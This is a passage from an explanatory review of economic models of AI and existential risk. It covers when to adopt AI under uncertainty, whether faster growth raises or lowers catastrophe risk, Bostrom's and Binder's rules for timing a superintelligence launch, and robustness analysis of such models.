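The planner is also risk neutral (γ = 0), so an extra dollar is worth the same however rich people become. That is well below the range of 1 to 7 that the evidence on risk aversion supports. Suppose a disaster permanently reduced consumption by 10%. At a 4% discount rate, a planner with a γ of 0 would value the loss at 7 years of current consumption if growth were 2.6% and at 50 years if it were 3.8%. With a γ of 1, the loss is worth 2.6 years at either growth rate. With a γ of 2, it is worth 1.7 years at the lower growth rate and 1.4 at the higher one, so faster growth makes the disaster slightly less bad.

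A higher γ would also shrink the benefits of adoption, so these figures alone don't determine the full model's result. But they show that faster growth no longer greatly increases the potential loss, which was the main reason for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman leave risk aversion to future work.

### If people learn only by using the technology

In the model so far, the planner learns about the danger just by waiting. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, questions this assumption. Some harms may become visible only when many people use a technology, in which case the planner would learn nothing about them by pausing adoption.

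The model, from a January 2024 draft by Gans, has two periods. The planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period and can extend adoption in the second. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damages h, which are larger than b. If AI is harmful and the planner adopts it in a share x of its possible uses, the planner discovers the harm with probability x. Universal adoption therefore reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

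If the planner can undo adoption, trying AI everywhere is worthwhile when

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (h + βb)

where μ is again the probability of harm and β is the weight on the second period. Take b = 1, h = 4 and β = 0.9. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if μ was below 25%. One who learns from use adopts it everywhere even if μ is 38%, accepting an expected loss at first in exchange for knowing whether to continue.

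If the planner cannot undo adoption, the best first step is often a partial one:

x = 1/2 + (b − μh) / (2βμ(h − b))

(The draft has algebraic slips in both formulas. These versions follow from the objective that it states.) The next table compares learning from use with what Gans calls lab learning, where tests can reveal harm without any adoption. It assumes that tests detect a harmful AI half of the time:

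| How the planner learns | Can the planner undo adoption? | First-period adoption, μ = 20% | First-period adoption, μ = 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| From tests | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| From tests | No | 0% | 0% |
| From use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| From use | No | 69% | 42% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions are closest to the third row, where the planner waits for more evidence before doing anything irreversible. In the last row, learning makes the optimistic planner more cautious and the pessimistic one bolder. Whether learning is a reason to delay therefore depends on how people learn, whether they can reverse course, and what they believe at the start.

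The result that faster growth should slow adoption relies on an argument for waiting. Gans's model weakens that argument, but it has no growth rate, so it doesn't test the result itself. The model also assumes that people learn from using a technology, which is hard to apply to extinction because nobody would be left to use what they learned. Learning from use would help only if smaller failures gave warning of larger ones.

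Acemoglu and Gans still disagree about policy. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Gans describes Acemoglu's solution as confining AI to safe domains, much as laboratories confine engineered pathogens. Gans objects that this would prevent experimentation, and is optimistic that people can manage the risks as they appear.

### Combining the ways of learning

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow both kinds of learning in one model. A company knows at least as much as the regulator about the dangers, but may care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success. They prove that the best policy for the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly than the cap, which preserves the option of stopping if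 bad news comes and leaves the regulator no worse off.

This conclusion is robust to whatever extra information the company has, unlike a recommendation to speed up or slow down. But it concerns only the form of the policy. To set the cap, the regulator must still work out how fast society should go, using its own estimates of the benefits and dangers.

Testing a technology on a limited number of users could provide some of the missing evidence without full adoption. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system immediately or try it in a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it.

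In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), AI becomes safer only through research, not through time or use. That research competes for computing power with serving customers and developing stronger models. In the paper's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, closing that gap would take at least 17 months, or twice as long if the research were half as productive. A pause during which the computing power went on serving customers would not narrow the gap.

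## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Faster progress lowers total risk if the danger comes from existing technology and further development can eventually make humanity safe, because people then spend less time in danger. If developing new technology is itself dangerous, faster progress can raise total risk. When both kinds of risk matter, the safest growth rate is above zero, but it could be below 1% or above 20%. These results assume that all technologies speed up together, so they may not apply if only AI speeds up.

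### Less time at each level

Suppose that the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so that all risk is state risk. Let a be the logarithm of the technology level and δ(a) the hazard at that level. If technology improves at a rate g, humanity takes da/g years to pass through each small step da. Adding up the hazard over all future levels gives

X = (1/g) × ∫ δ(a) da

and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X). Doubling g halves X, however the hazard rises and falls along the way.

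For example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year until technology is eight times as advanced as it is today, and zero after that. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 104 years and humanity has a 59% chance of surviving it. At 4%, it lasts 52 years and the chance is 77%.

This argument is the core of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). It works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero, and quickly enough for X to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress can't make it more likely but can still make it happen sooner. A civilisation that faces a permanent hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, and one that faces 1% lasts 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and anyone who values the extra centuries has a reason to slow down even if catastrophe is certain.

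Stopping progress altogether would keep the annual risk of catastrophe at today's level forever. If that risk is 0.1%, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving 693 years and no chance of surviving indefinitely.

### Why a richer society might become safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Aschenbrenner (2019), in a first draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, offered an economic one. In that draft, the hazard is

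δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption and H its total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and locks on nuclear weapons. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of 0.4 for ε and 0.3 for β, doubling both kinds of output raises the hazard by 7%. If a fixed share of workers and scientists produced safety goods, the hazard would therefore grow without limit.

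But the share can change. When γ is above 1, as people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive, so they move workers and scientists into safety. The hazard first rises with the size of the economy, then falls as safety spending catches up. Aschenbrenner calls this hump an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), the working paper that followed, suggests that humanity may now be on the rising side of the curve, in a "time of perils".

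In the draft's simulation, raising population growth from 1% to 2% a year for 30 years speeds up the whole economy. Risk is then higher for centuries, but humanity's chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%. Survival becomes more likely only if the speed-up leaves the economy permanently larger. If 40 years of faster growth are followed by 40 years of slower growth that cancel out the extra growth, the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points.

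The improvement also depends on the exponents ε and β, which nobody has measured. Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending from which to estimate them. Catastrophe becomes certain in this model if (ε − β)/β exceeds the long-run percentage growth in output per person that research yields for each 1% of population growth, which Aschenbrenner puts between 0.5 and 2. The ratio is 0.33 in the simulation, but raising ε from 0.4 to 0.46 would make it 0.53. If the threshold is 0.5, this small change would reduce the chance of survival to zero, however fast technology advances. There is also little reason to expect the exponents to stay constant, since future safety technologies may be far more effective than present ones.

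Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version uses a simpler formula:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the technology level, which is also the most that people could consume, and x is the share of A that they consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. If x stays the same, a higher A always means more danger.

Cutting x by 1% costs 0.01 × C^(1−γ) of welfare this year, where C is now A × x. It also lowers the hazard by about β%, which saves 0.01 × β × δ × V, where V is the value of humanity's future. A planner who has begun to sacrifice consumption continues until the two are equal:

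C^(1−γ) = β × δ × V

When γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling, so in the long run the hazard δ has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). Quadrupling consumption C then halves the hazard if γ is 1.5 and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. Even an impatient planner eventually makes the world safe, because this happens at any positive discount rate. When γ is 1 or less, V keeps growing with consumption, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain. The evidence on risk aversion supports a range of γ with 1 at the bottom.

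Survival also requires β to be greater than α. Otherwise, even a society that spent all its gains from new technology on safety could not make itself safer without becoming poorer.

### How long the benefit takes to arrive

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model with γ at 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate at 2%. In their simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at about 0.18% in 25 years and then declines slowly. Humanity's chance of surviving forever is about 65%. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise that chance to at least 81%, while a one-off jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise it by only 0.7 percentage points.

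These figures cover all future time, but the effect reverses over shorter periods. Solving the model's equations shows that the ten-year jump makes a catastrophe more likely within any period of up to about 100 years, because it brings the most dangerous decades closer. If progress halted today, the cumulative risk would stay lower than under continued growth for about 270 years and be higher after that.

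A reader in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's paper, asked why its graphs cover hundreds of years when most debate about AI risk looks 20 to 100 years ahead. In this simulation, someone who cares only about the next 50 years should oppose the jump, while someone who cares about all future generations should welcome it, even if both accept all the model's numbers. If the hazard declined faster, the wait for a net benefit would be shorter, but there would still be a wait whenever progress first makes the world more dangerous.

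### When speed itself is dangerous

All the risk considered so far has been state risk. Suppose transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, adds a yearly hazard proportional to g^z. If z is 1, as in Jones's models, each discovery carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one. If z is above 1, doubling the speed of progress more than doubles the yearly hazard, perhaps because researchers have less time to check each step.

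Let S and T be the weights on state risk and transition risk over a given stretch of progress. The time that it takes is proportional to 1/g, so the total hazard is

(S + T × g^z) / g = S/g + T × g^(z−1)

When z is 1, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as g rises, so faster progress is always safer. When z is below 1, both terms shrink. But when z is above 1, faster progress lowers state risk and raises transition risk. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

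−S/g² + (z − 1) × T × g^(z−2) = 0, so g = (S / ((z − 1) × T))^(1/z)

This safest growth rate is above zero for any positive S and T. With z at 2, it is 2% if S/T is 0.0004 and 20% if S/T is 0.04. In terms of today's world, the lower value means that half of the hazard at 2% growth comes from speed, and the higher value means that 1% of it does. The next table gives the safest rate for other cases, again assuming that growth today is 2%:

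| Share of today's hazard that comes from speed | z = 1.5 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 20% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Faster progress lowers the total risk in all three columns if speed accounts for 10% of the hazard or less, and raises it in all three if speed accounts for 90%. In between, the answer can depend on z. Faster progress lowers the total as long as today's state hazard is more than z − 1 times today's transition hazard. A decision therefore requires only a rough comparison of the two hazards, not an estimate of either one, but forecasts of extinction risk rarely separate them.

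If all the risk came from transitions, stopping growth would be safest. A tiny amount of state risk raises the safest growth rate only slightly above zero. With z at 2 and a state hazard one ten-thousandth as large as the transition hazard, the safest rate is 0.02% a year, which is close to stagnation.

Safety policy can make faster development less harmful. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner spends more on safety when development is faster. Once that spending is under way, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2, this limit is 5 if γ is 1.5, 3 if γ is 2, and 1.3 if γ is 7.

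The limit is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that one safety measure covers every experiment running at the same time. That may be true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not of protective equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that the limit is only 1 until the planner starts to give up consumption for safety, which is still 25 years away in their simulation.

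### From "growth leads to safety" to a safest speed

The main claim of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) has become weaker since the first version. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner summed up the early argument as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". An earlier 2024 working paper version said that acceleration "typically" lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. By December 2024, the abstract limited this claim to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every technology equally, and listed severe policy failures and danger from speed itself as exceptions.

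*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 version) says in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that growth below this rate involves no trade-off between consumption and safety. The abstract no longer says that acceleration usually makes the world safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that gives the same reasoning as the formula above. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate is finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

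The new claim is more robust because it allows for transition risk, but it is less useful as guidance. If the safest growth rate is above zero, that is a reason not to stop growth for ever, but a government still can't infer whether today's growth is too fast or too slow. 2PM, a business publication, overlooks this limitation when it concludes from the paper that slowing down usually makes disaster more likely. That conclusion follows only if the world is growing more slowly than the safest rate, and the table above shows that it could easily be growing faster.

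### If policy does not respond to wealth

The Kuznets curve depends on a planner who balances safety against consumption for all of humanity, and no such planner exists. A world with one would not have built nuclear weapons. Countries acquire them because they fear each other, and that fear does not disappear as they get richer. Greater wealth would not necessarily end a race to develop AI either.

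Short-sightedness may matter even more than rivalry. About one person in 24 lives in the United States, so an American government that counted everyone's lives equally would value preventing extinction about 24 times as highly as one that counted only Americans. Counting all future generations equally could raise that value by far more. But in a race, caring about the distant future can also increase the danger, because it gives a government more to gain from controlling that future.

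Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or reverse their result. They argue that a slowdown lowers total risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the safety that growth would eventually bring. They also say their model is not a case against regulation, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. There is some evidence that societies respond this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy is a shift towards safety. But that spending addresses a danger that has developed over decades, and it doesn't show that governments would respond in time to a faster one.

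Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary time of perils, according to *Summary*, an outline of *High risk, low reward*. But Thorstad objects that the 2020 model ties risk to consumption, when technological growth is a more plausible source of the worst dangers, which consuming less would not necessarily reduce. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this criticism because its hazard rises directly with technology. But it still assumes that people can make any technology safe enough by giving up enough consumption. This assumption is reasonable for a dangerous product that a government can ban, but less so for knowledge that a small group could use in secret.

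### Does speeding up AI alone count?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up only some technologies is disastrous. The hazard is A × x, where A is now the level of dangerous technology and x is an index that falls as safety tools and policies improve. After t years, x is 1/(1 + t)², however fast the dangerous technology advances. If A is (1 + t)^k, the total hazard over all time is 1/(1 − k) for any k below 1. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore 37% if the dangerous technology does not advance (k = 0), 26% if k is ¼ and 14% if k is ½. If k is 1 or more, the chance is zero.

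Speeding up AI could resemble this example. AI may help with vaccines and other protective technologies, but if its capabilities grow faster than researchers learn to control it, the acceleration is not sector-neutral. Gan models a company whose AI improves from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. In this model, quadrupling the company's computing power doubles the speed at which it develops stronger AI. Safety research speeds up only if it gets a larger share of the computing power, and a 20-fold increase in that share makes safety research only 2.7 times as fast.

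In Gan's model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, half of it state risk and half transition risk. If safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would raise the risk to almost 76%, because the current AI would remain in use for another year. This agrees with the simple model, where a slowdown only adds state risk.

The pause can lower the risk instead of raising it if safety research continues in the meantime. Gan sets the productivity of this research so that the pause lowers the risk to 40%, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Moving the computing power that normally builds stronger AI into safety research would lower the risk further, to 15%. These figures are no more reliable than that judgement, but the conclusion that a pause can lower the risk doesn't depend on them. A pause helps whenever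 the research done during it removes more future danger than the current AI adds over the same period.

This also means that a pause can come too late. If safety research continues at its usual rate, a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the total risk, because the current AI is already very dangerous by then and little development remains that the new safety knowledge could make safer.

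*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* likewise suggests that if transformative AI is close, a few years of differential technological development could be valuable. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. This suggestion is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, which concerns only the overall speed of technological progress.

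The case for speeding up only AI is stronger if AI would reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose that these dangers together pose a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and that safe AI would end them. Delaying AI by a year then lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 5%, the delay makes humanity safer if it removes more than a fiftieth of that risk. If the risk is 0.38%, as the median superforecaster estimates, the delay would have to remove more than a quarter of it.

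## Which conclusions about delaying superintelligence survive a change of inputs?

Delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep dying of disease and old age in the meantime. In a model that counts only people now alive, a higher starting risk or a longer life expectancy without AI never shortens the best delay. Faster safety research and heavier discounting can each lengthen or shorten it. The length of the best delay depends most on whether future generations count.

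### Forty years of life or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy when

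(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97%. The reasoning is the same as in Jones's extension to longer lives, except that lifespans grow 35-fold instead of doubling.

The 97% cut-off depends heavily on the inputs. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years of life expected with superintelligence count for only 33 and the 40 expected without it count for 18, so the cut-off drops to 44%. Bostrom told one reader that the 97% figure means only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below that, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

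### The launch rule

A planner who can wait has a better option than launching now or never. Bostrom assumes that research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (2.5%), m₁ the chance after it (0.07%), p the current risk from launching, and r the rate at which that risk falls. Waiting one more year adds r × p / m₁ expected years of life through the lower risk, plus the year itself. It costs m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁, which is the chance of dying before the launch times the years that the person would then miss. The two sides balance when p reaches

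launch level = (1 − m₁/m₀) / (1 + r/m₀)

The planner waits while the risk is above this level and launches otherwise. For example, if research cuts the risk by 5% a year, the launch level is 32%. At that point, another year of research would add 23 expected years of life plus the year itself, and the chance of dying first would subtract 24.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch level | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Wait from a 95% risk |
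|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The rate r is continuous, so a 50% yearly cut corresponds to an r of 0.69.)

The starting risk doesn't affect the launch level, only how long research takes to reach it, so a more dangerous AI never justifies a shorter wait. Faster research always lowers the launch level, but it can lengthen or shorten the wait. When research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and when it is very fast, the risk soon falls to the launch level. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at just under ten years, when research cuts the risk by 7–8% a year.

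In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the planner eventually launches even if the average person always has 40 years left to live. The planner launches when the risk falls to a certain level. If the planner decides today to wait three years, then a year later the risk is lower and the launch level is the same, so two years of waiting remain. One reader had worried that the planner might choose a new three-year wait every year and never launch.

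Another reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary and argued that a million years would favour immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that the later models, which include discounting and curvature, don't give that result. The simple rule doesn't either. With a 50% starting risk and a 5% yearly cut, raising life expectancy after launch from 1,400 years to infinity shortens the wait only from 8.8 years to 8.2, while lowering it to 60 years lengthens the wait to 30 years.

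### Who is waiting

The launch level always falls when people have longer to live without AI, because waiting is then less dangerous for them. The next table again uses a 50% starting risk and a 5% yearly cut:

| Years of life left without AI | Launch level | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | None |
| 20 | 49% | 6 months |
| 40 | 32% | 9 years |
| 60 | 23% | 15 years |
| 80 | 18% | 19 years |

People of different ages therefore have conflicting interests, even if they agree about every risk. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Someone who thinks years after about 70 add little value to a life would reach the opposite conclusion, since the young would then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view because, he argues, old age seems less valuable mainly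 because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end.

### Discounting and a better life

In Ord's generalisation of Jones's gamble, the discount rate cancels out because AI makes every year better by the same proportion. Discounting matters in Bostrom's model because most of the benefit is extra years in the distant future. Bostrom reports that a higher discount rate delays the launch if the quality of life stays the same, but hastens it if life would become much better. A planner who discounts more cares less about those distant years, but is also less willing to wait for a better life.

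The formula in the paper's appendix shows exactly when the direction changes. If life after the launch is Q times as good as before, heavier discounting hastens the launch when

(Q − 1) × r > m₀ − m₁

Whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the wait therefore depends on the speed of safety research, which Bostrom's summary leaves out, as well as on the quality gain. If life becomes twice as good, a higher discount rate lengthens the wait when research cuts the risk by less than about 2.4% a year and shortens it when the cut is larger. Bostrom's tables fit this. From a starting risk of 80%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31 if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, but shortens it from 12 years to 10 if the cut is 10% a year. For a given quality gain and research speed, the direction is the same at every discount rate.

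A better life after the launch of superintelligence never lengthens the wait, and can shorten it only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, a planner won't launch while the risk is above 34%, however good that life would be. A planner who starts at a 50% risk therefore waits at least three and a half years, because launching sooner would lower the chance of ever enjoying that life.

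### When extra years lose value

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. To account for this, Bostrom applies the standard curvature formula to quality-adjusted, discounted years of life. The formula's parameter, γ, measures how fast extra years lose value, unlike the γ in Jones's model, which applies to consumption. Estimates from health economics imply that γ for years of life is about 0.15 to 0.35.

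Raising γ, which sets the curvature, never shortens the best wait in any of the 49 combinations of starting risk and research speed in Bostrom's tables. Suppose life is twice as good after the launch, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk starts at 50% and is cut by 10% a year. The best wait is then 6.7 years without curvature, 7.7 years when γ is 0.15, 8.4 when it is 0.26 and 9.0 when it is 0.35.

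Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. That holds when γ, the risk-aversion parameter, is within the estimated range. But the estimates come from people's answers about ordinary lifespans, and the model applies them to lives of many centuries. If γ were 1 or more, the formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, and the planner would refuse to launch today at any risk above zero.

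Curvature also makes the launch level depend somewhat on the starting risk. A higher starting risk means a longer wait, and people who have waited longer have already lived more years, so they lose less if the launch fails. With a yearly cut of 10%, the launch level is 20.6% from a starting risk of 50% and 21.6% from a starting risk of 99%. With a yearly cut of 1%, the launch levels are 48% and 60%.

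### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom advises developing superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely, because he argues that researchers will learn much faster once they can study the actual system. In his model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

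Bostrom's eight scenarios differ in how soon the system exists and how quickly research advances, and he runs each one with seven starting risks. The planner pauses in 44 of these 56 cases, mostly for a few months to a few years. But 32 of the 44 pauses end at exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the moments when research slows down in the model.

The launch rule explains this. When the yearly cut in risk drops from 25% to 5%, the launch level jumps from about 12% to 37% (ignoring curvature), so risks between those levels become acceptable. If the system exists today and carries a 50% risk, the risk falls to 26% after 1.3 years and the planner launches. If the 25% phase lasted 2.7 years instead of one, the same planner would pause for three years and launch at 16%. The case for some pause therefore requires only a period when research is fast and the risk is still high. The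 conclusion that the pause should be short depends on an invented timetable.

The advice to build the system quickly before pausing has weaker support, because the model assumes that rushing adds no danger, which rules out transition risk that rises with the speed of progress. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 50%, and research cuts that risk by 5% a year until the system is built. In the model, a planner who could choose the timing would build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before it would otherwise have existed.

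The direction of background mortality's effect is more dependable. If people's yearly chance of dying fell to 0.07% as soon as the system existed, the best pause would lengthen or stay the same in all 56 cases. If it doubled instead, perhaps because weaker AI had made the world more dangerous, the best pause would shorten or stay the same in all 56. The size of the change varies widely. In one scenario with an 80% starting risk, the best pause of 6.3 years becomes 18 years with the lower mortality and 2.6 years with the doubled mortality.

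Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know the risk and runs tests during the pause. A system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing each test, so repeated failures suggest that it is dangerous. Testing lengthens the average pause in four scenarios and shortens it in the other four. In one of the latter, it cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the planner no longer holds back systems that seem safe. The planner is better off with tests in all eight scenarios. This should be very robust, because a planner can always ignore a test, so free information can't make the best plan worse. But as Bostrom notes, the people in charge must act sensibly on the results.

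Real pauses may also differ from the ones a planner would choose. Bostrom lists many ways they could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries or into the military, or by turning into a permanent ban. A leading developer that paused only until its rivals caught up would avoid many of these problems, but current leads are only a few months.

### If future generations count

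In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future people and most of what living people want beyond their own well-being. Many people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Haggstrom argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom doesn't discuss.

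Bostrom replied to readers with similar complaints that the interests of existing people are only one part of a plausible ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. The paper also argues that people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out their concern for their parents, which favours speed. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

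Even modest concern for future people delays the best launch date by years. One reader rebuilt the simplest timing model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a planner who ignores future generations launches after eight months, when the risk is 19%, and people can expect to live 1,120 years. A planner who accepts the 10% loss waits 11 years, which lowers the risk to 6% and life expectancy to 1,008 years. The reader found that this concern delayed launch by at least four years in every case in Bostrom's first table of waiting times, so immediate launch was never best.

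An earlier model takes this concern to its limit by counting only whether humanity survives. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, assumes that superintelligence, if it works, protects humanity from all other threats. If those threats cause extinction at a rate of b a year, the planner launches when the risk falls to

b / (b + r)

This is Bostrom's rule with b in place of m₀ and no deaths after the launch. Changing an input therefore has an effect in the same direction, and the wait still rises and then falls as research gets faster. The numbers are very different, because humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die. With Binder's illustrative values of 0.1% a year for b and a 10% yearly cut in risk, the planner launches when the risk falls to just under 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. From a starting risk of 50%, that means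 waiting 38 years instead of nine.

Binder also shows how safety research could backfire. A government that cares mainly about its own survival faces more danger each year than humanity does, so it will accept a higher risk when launching superintelligence. If its yearly danger is 1%, it will launch once the risk falls to about 9%. Suppose researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 5%. The government now launches, although humanity would have been safer if the government had waited for the risk to fall below 1%.

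### Other ways to live longer

Several readers pointed out that medicine might greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom shows that this would justify longer delays but never estimates how likely it is. Even in the simplest case, a 10% chance that everyone could live 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise life expectancy without it from 40 years to 176 and lower the 97% cut-off to 87%. A 50% chance would lower the cut-off to 49%.

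Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that new treatments might take a long time to reach most of the world. AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which Bostrom sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. He gave no probability, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is unknown.

### Two errors

The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model also found a mistake in the first table of waiting times. For a 95% starting risk and a 1% yearly cut, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% starting risk. The launch rule gives the correct figure, 31.4 years. The correction doesn't change the direction of any effect.

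Houlden's extension of Jones's model contained a more serious error. The extension adds growth without AI, lets safety improve during a pause, and calculates how long the pause should be. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had returned the best option near its starting point, even when a better one lay further away. In the corrected results, some planners should pause who did not pause at all in the original table.

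## Is agreement among models evidence?

When several models agree on the direction of an effect, this can show that the direction doesn't depend on the assumptions that differ between them, but not that their shared assumptions are true. In most growth–risk models, a planner maximises expected utility, acts for everyone, takes the probability of catastrophe as given, and values extinction at zero. Under most changes to these assumptions, the tolerable risk still falls as γ rises, but the effect can reverse when countries race to build AI and the loser becomes poorer.

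### Robust and fragile theorems

Philosophers call the comparison of similar models robustness analysis, an idea that comes from ecology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, argued that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision and specify only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, so that the predictions are inequalities.

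Such models still contain false simplifications, so Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a biological assumption. If the models all give similar results, those results probably come from the shared assumption.

Levins also described a result that fails this test. In a standard equation for population growth, species that can multiply faster have smaller average populations, because their numbers also fall faster when they exceed what the environment can support. Adding one term for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result.

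Philosophers' favourite example of a robust result is the Volterra principle, which comes from a model of predators and prey:

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P the number of predators, r the growth rate of the prey and m the death rate of the predators. The constant a measures how often predators catch prey, and b how many new predators each catch supports. Both populations stay constant when V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A poison that kills both species raises m and lowers r, so prey become more numerous and predators fewer. Ecologists have found the same effect in models where prey can hide or predators can get full.

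Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, defended the method against its critics. Weisberg's procedure has four steps:

1. Find a result that a group of models share.
2. Identify the common structure that produces it.
3. Interpret that structure as something in the world.
4. Look for conditions under which the connection breaks.

The outcome is a "robust theorem", which states that the result follows if the structure is present and other things are equal. One example is that a planner tolerates less extinction risk if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster as people get richer. This doesn't hold if people would become poorer without AI.

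### Changing numbers, equations and frameworks

In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) distinguish three kinds of robustness. A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the model's numbers change, structural robustness if it still holds when the model's assumptions change, and representational robustness if it still holds in a different kind of model. They showed that the Volterra principle has representational robustness by simulating individual animals instead of writing equations for whole populations.

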